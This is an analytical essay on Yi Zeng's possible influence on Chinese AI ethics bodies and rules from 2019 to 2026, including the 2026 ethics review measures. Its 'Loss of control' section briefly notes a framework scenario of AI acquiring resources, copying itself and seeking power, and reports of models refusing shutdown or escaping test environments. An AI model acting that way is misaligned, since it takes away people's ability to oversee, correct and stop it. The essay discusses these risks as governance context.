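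Later documents repeat such wording, but this does not by itself show that a committee member drafted them. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which China's foreign ministry published in 2023, repeats two phrases of the first national principle word for word. One makes humanity's common well-being the goal of AI development, and the other makes societal security and respect for human rights and interests its premise. A People's Daily commentary (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as saying, in the same Chinese words as the 2021 Norms, that AI must always remain under human control.

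The alliance's pledge is a useful check because it came from a Chinese body with a different sponsor. It covers platform monopolies, the life cycle, traceability, cooperation across disciplines and borders, and continuing research on AI's potential risks. In places it is closer to the Beijing text than the national text is. For example, the pledge and the Beijing text both refer to the progress of "society and human civilization", while the national text mentions only human civilisation. The check is imperfect because the draft pledge came out six days after the Beijing text, so the pledge's drafters could have borrowed from it.

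Zhu compared the same three Chinese texts of 2019 by topic. Besides five principles common around the world (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy), all three included diversity and inclusivity, and openness and sharing. The comparison is only a short passage in a review of 262 Chinese journal articles, but it suggests that those two themes were common in Chinese policy circles, not peculiar to Zeng. Zhu also writes that most of the concerns of Zeng, Huang Tiejun and other prominent scholars "evolved into" the guidelines, "given their dominance of those committees". Zhu infers this from committee membership and does not trace any clause of the national text to a scholar.

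Zeng himself grouped the national committee's text with the Beijing text in his slides from about the end of 2020, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, which sort AI principles into schools of thought. Both appear under "AI for Sustainable Development", along with the United Arab Emirates and an initiative called AI4Good. "Harmonious AI" is a separate category. Zeng was classifying broad visions of AI rather than wording, and he had worked on both texts, so the grouping mainly shows that he saw them as compatible. He also reported that no proposal covered more than 70 per cent of the "finer topics" in his collection, which by then held at least 76 proposals.

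Two of the close matches are harder to explain by widely shared ideas or official language. One is revocation, which is not in the pledge or the OECD's principles. However, both groups of drafters could have taken the idea from the EU's data protection law, which has given people a right to withdraw consent since May 2018.

The other is the passage on future AI, and even part of that has an official precedent. In October 2018 Xi had told the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, to strengthen the assessment and prevention of AI's potential risks. That precedent does not cover the rest of the passage, which combines attention to more advanced systems with the aim of keeping AI beneficial permanently. Zeng had recommended planning for AGI and superintelligence in 2018, so he is a natural candidate to have suggested it. But Huang also belonged to both bodies, and any other committee member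 could have read the Beijing text in the three weeks before 17 June. If the passage did come from the Beijing text, someone replaced the named technologies with the vaguer "more advanced" AI.

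## How the ideas moved between Chinese governance bodies, and where they stopped

The wording of the 2019 texts leaves Zeng's influence on them uncertain, but his later posts gave him other ways to pass ideas between official bodies. Inside China, the main connections were MOST's pilot cities, a national ethics committee he joined, and an institute he founded in Beijing. There is stronger evidence that these connections existed than that Zeng's ideas spread through them.

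### The pilot zones

MOST wanted the national principles to reach the cities through its AI pilot zones. The 11 zones that Zeng described to Jia in 2020 included Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Tianjin and Hangzhou. Their task covered local regulations as well as principles. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, also describes MOST pressing city governments to do more on AI ethics in the zones.

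Zeng's one concrete example of what came after the Beijing AI Principles was a technical platform for data privacy and safe machine learning, which Beijing was working on with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two universities and companies such as Megvii. The platform could help developers follow the national principles on privacy and security, but it is not a local rule.

On 30 August 2022 the standing committee of Shenzhen's people's congress passed *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), a regulation to promote the AI industry, which took effect on 1 November. It has a chapter on "governance principles and measures" and, unlike anything the national committee published, it is law. However, Article 1 bases the regulation on the principles of existing laws and administrative regulations and on local conditions, and does not mention the Governance Principles. No known source connects Zeng to the regulation.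 Even if it closely copied the national text, that would be evidence of the national committee's influence on Shenzhen, but would reveal little about the influence of any one member.

### The ethics sub-committee and the Beijing institute

Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, an undated biography from a British research programme, also lists Zeng as a board member of a second national body, the AI ethics sub-committee of China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The parent committee covers the ethics of science in general and is separate from Xue Lan's AI governance committee. China's later rules on reviewing AI projects grew out of this wider science ethics system, so a seat there was probably closer to the rule-making than a seat on Xue's committee.

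The biography does not give the date of his appointment. SCAI's profile from April 2025 lists him on the governance committee but not on the sub-committee. He may have joined the sub-committee later, or the shorter profile may have left it out. There is no public account of what he proposed there.

The third connection is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, where Zeng is founding dean. According to a description published with AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), the institute aims to connect safety research with industry self-regulation and government oversight, share Beijing's experience with other provinces, and contribute to national strategy. These are the institute's own ambitions, and the description mentions no rule or policy that resulted from the institute's work.

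AIR Net is better evidence that the people involved were in contact. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh launched this international research network as co-chairs in November 2025, with Xue Lan on its advisory board. One of its expert members, Kai Wei, directs an AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). This gave Zeng a link to the ministry that led the ethics review rules five months after the launch. In its founding statement, the network asks researchers to turn their work into policy proposals and to help adjust "agile governance", the eighth of the committee's 2019 principles. Here an idea from the national text did move with Zeng to a new body, but that body has no power over regulation.

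By then he also co-chaired the World Internet Conference's AI committee and co-led its programme on AI safety and governance. According to China Daily (2025), the programme released a report on a global governance framework at the conference's Wuzhen summit on 8 November.

Abroad, Zeng served on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics, the World Health Organization's group on AI for health and the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. MERICS notes that Chinese experts contributed to the UNESCO group's draft recommendations but does not single out his part. He is not on the UN's newer scientific panel, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List*, 2026). The two Chinese scientists on the candidate list were Song Haitao and Wang Jian (Li, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese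 scientists*, 2026).

### Ethics review, from 2020 to 2026

Ethics review is the easiest idea to trace through these bodies, because Zeng supported it early and it later became a requirement. In 2020 Jia asked him whether AI research should go before review boards, as medical research does. He answered that "in theory" China should promote AI ethics committees to serve education, academia and industry, whose members should work with technical staff on the same projects. He also proposed online public platforms where anyone could get an evaluation or training. He expected more self-regulation from researchers and companies, but called the government's "top-down design and execution" essential.

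Zeng was supporting an idea that others already held. The interviewer had raised the comparison with medicine, and Zeng said that some Chinese institutions and companies already had such committees. According to MERICS, Guo Rui, a scholar at Renmin University, was also calling for them.

MOST took up the idea in July 2021, in guidelines that asked universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal review boards, according to Sheehan's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022). The committee's Ethical Norms followed two months later. In September 2023 MOST and nine other bodies issued *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), trial measures on ethics review across the sciences. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, noted that earlier policies on science ethics had been mostly general guidance, with few rules that an organisation could apply. Article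 4 of the measures requires institutions working on AI to have a review board if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zeng's employer, was one of the ten issuing bodies, but that is weak evidence that Zeng himself took part.

On 3 April 2026 MIIT and nine other agencies issued trial measures specifically for AI. The measures apply to AI research and development that may threaten human dignity, health, public order or the environment, among other things. The project's leader must apply to the organisation's review board with a description of the algorithms and data sources, an assessment of the ethical risks and an emergency plan. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full unofficial translation of the measures.

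A full review needs at least five board members at the meeting, though two are enough for low-risk projects. The board must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The board normally has 30 days to approve a project, require changes or refuse it, but an emergency review should generally take no more than 72 hours. It then checks approved projects, usually at least once a year, and can suspend or end them if the risks change. Organisations without a suitable board can use an outside "service center", which local authorities or ministries may set up.

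Some projects also need a second review by experts whom a government department selects. The current list covers:

- human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

In the translated text, Article 9 refers back to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which requires a board only for ethically sensitive research. Geopolitechs describes the duty more broadly in its commentary, writing that all universities, research institutions and companies developing AI must establish a board.

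English-language coverage in China tends to understate the measures. *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (China Daily, 2026) and *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) both call them a "guideline". The measures contain no scale of fines, but unlike the committee's Norms, they provide for penalties under other laws, including those on cybersecurity and personal information (Article 32).

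No known source connects Zeng to the drafting of the 2026 measures, but their wording suggests some influence from his committee. Five of the seven principles in Article 3 also appear in the 2023 measures for science in general. MIIT and its partners added the other two for AI, and both match basic norms in the committee's 2021 code.

| Principle in the 2026 measures | In the 2023 measures | Among the 2021 basic norms |
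|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Yes | Yes |
| Respect for life and rights | Yes | No |
| Fairness and justice | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable control of risks | Yes | No |
| Openness and transparency | Yes | No |
| Privacy and security | No | Yes |
| Controllable and trustworthy AI | No | Yes |

An earlier draft, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, lacked the principle on privacy but had one on strengthening accountability, another of the committee's basic norms. Article 1 of the final text promotes "fairness, justice, harmony, safety", the same four values in the same order as Article 1 of the Norms. Someone drafting the measures probably had the Norms at hand. Still, privacy and trustworthy AI were common themes, and CAICT had its own programme on trustworthy AI within MIIT's sphere.

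The official account of the new measures' origins does not mention the committee. Article 1 lists their basis as the law on scientific progress, the government's 2022 opinions on science ethics and the 2023 measures. Wei Yiming, an expert whom Yao quotes, calls the new measures an extension and refinement of the existing science ethics framework. Some of the committee's language still seems to have reached the new measures, although they do not cite the Norms.

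The service centres are the part closest to Zeng's 2020 proposal, since they offer outside organisations training and advice as well as reviews. But he proposed online platforms open to anyone, whereas the centres work under government supervision and can issue decisions. Outside centres are also an obvious solution for small companies that cannot staff a board, so the resemblance is not good evidence that the idea came from him.

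### Which agencies make the rules

Zeng's committee was most closely connected to MOST, which was a disadvantage once other agencies began writing binding rules. In January 2022 Sheehan described three competing approaches. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was writing rules for online algorithms. CAICT was developing ways to test and certify AI systems. MOST took the lightest approach, publishing ethical principles and relying on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought this was out of step with the government's increasingly direct control of technology, and that the mismatch could weaken MOST's efforts.

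The CAC had more power than the committee. It published 30 draft rules for recommendation algorithms in August 2021, a month before the committee's Norms. It later led the work on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (AI-made images, sound and text) and generative AI services.

One of MOST's ideas did reach the CAC, whose three-year plan for governing algorithms mentioned ethics review boards in companies. Sheehan thought MOST had probably asked for this. That is a reasonable inference from the ministry's known preferences, but it is not evidence that Zeng, or even the committee, was involved.

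The three approaches have since become less separate. According to CSET, the CAC's parent office helped write the draft ethics review measures. Article 26 of the final text lets a project skip the second review if rules such as those on generative AI already subject it to registration or approval that includes ethical requirements. Ethics review is also no longer just something MOST encourages companies to do.

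The largest change is that Article 29 puts MIIT, together with other departments, in charge of ethics governance for AI, while MOST still coordinates science ethics nationally. Sheehan had suggested that MIIT might gain influence as AI spread beyond the internet. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that MIIT started a pilot programme for the review system in May 2026. The programme begins in provinces with "national pilot zones for AI industrial innovation and application", which have a different name from MOST's zones. The provinces' tasks include refining their review rules and turning experience into technical standards. This resembles the local work that Zeng described in 2020, but under a different ministry.

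On 17 July 2026, MIIT also guided the release of an international action plan on AI ethics at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's summary, the plan covers agile governance and ethics throughout AI's life cycle, both themes of the committee's 2019 principles. These were standard terms in Chinese policy by then, and Xinhua's report does not mention the committee.

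### Loss of control

The idea of planning for more advanced AI had a similar history. Zeng urged it in 2018, and the committee's 2019 principles called for research on the risks of such AI, but the 2021 Norms dropped that passage. The subject returned in a September 2024 safety framework under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this framework was the first to set out a future loss-of-control scenario, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a principle on preventing loss of control.

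That principle is also in the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, compiled under the CAC's guidance and released in September 2026. Clause 1.5 calls for stronger prevention of risks such as AI agents behaving uncontrollably. It proposes a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control (始终处于人类控制之下).

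The final phrase is also in the committee's Norms, but by September 2026 the drafters had a more authoritative source in Xi Jinping, who had used it in Shanghai in July. The framework also describes recent reports of models that refused to shut down or broke out of test environments, so the drafters had reason to take the risk seriously even without Zeng's 2018 paper.

Neither Zeng nor his institute has been shown to have contributed to the framework. The preface credits specialist bodies, research institutes and companies as groups, and any individual credits would be in the acknowledgements at the end. A name there would show that the person or institute contributed to a long document, but not that they wrote clause 1.5.

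Framework 3.0 is itself soft law. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, who says that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The CAC has an advantage over MOST's committee because it also regulates companies, which therefore have good reason to read its recommendations as a sign of future enforcement.

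### Whether the committee is still active

The committee still appears to exist, but there is little sign of activity. Fudan University's *Xue Lan* (2026), a profile dated 16 July, lists him as the committee's director. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* also describes him as chair, in an introduction to remarks he made in Washington in May 2026. But biographies often still list a title after the work has stopped, and the committee's last known publication is the Ethical Norms of September 2021. It may still give private advice. The ethics review measures give it no role, and MIIT has the authority to interpret them together with other departments.

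### The criticism that the principles were ineffective

In 2021, MERICS accepted that many Chinese researchers were sincerely concerned about ethics, but found a large gap between the published principles and practice. The government was using AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling, especially of Uighurs in Xinjiang. Companies that promised to develop AI responsibly were also selling products to the police. The companies had little power to resist the state and good financial reasons to cooperate.

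Megvii is a difficult case for defenders of the national committee. Megvii executive Yin Qi was a member, and the company had its own principles and an ethics committee meant to oversee them. MERICS nevertheless names Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities. It adds that one foreign expert listed as a member of Megvii's ethics committee said he had never joined, and that it was unclear whether the ethics committee had changed anything.

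Defenders of soft law usually say that it prepares the way for firmer rules. Xue Lan made a version of this argument when the Norms came out, in an interview published by Schwarzman College, which he heads at Tsinghua. He said the Norms gave companies a clear standard and government departments a useful guide. Later events partly support him. Review boards went from a recommendation in 2021 to a requirement for sensitive research in 2023, and the 2026 measures contain principles that match the committee's. But the CAC was already writing binding rules before the Norms appeared, so China would probably have regulated AI without the Norms.

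The reply is much weaker on surveillance. The 2026 measures do require reviewers to consider discrimination, which could in principle affect a company developing ethnic profiling software. But the list for second review includes algorithms that could mobilise the public and has no separate category for police surveillance. The reviewers are also either inside the organisation or under government supervision, so when the state is the customer, they face much the same pressures MERICS described.
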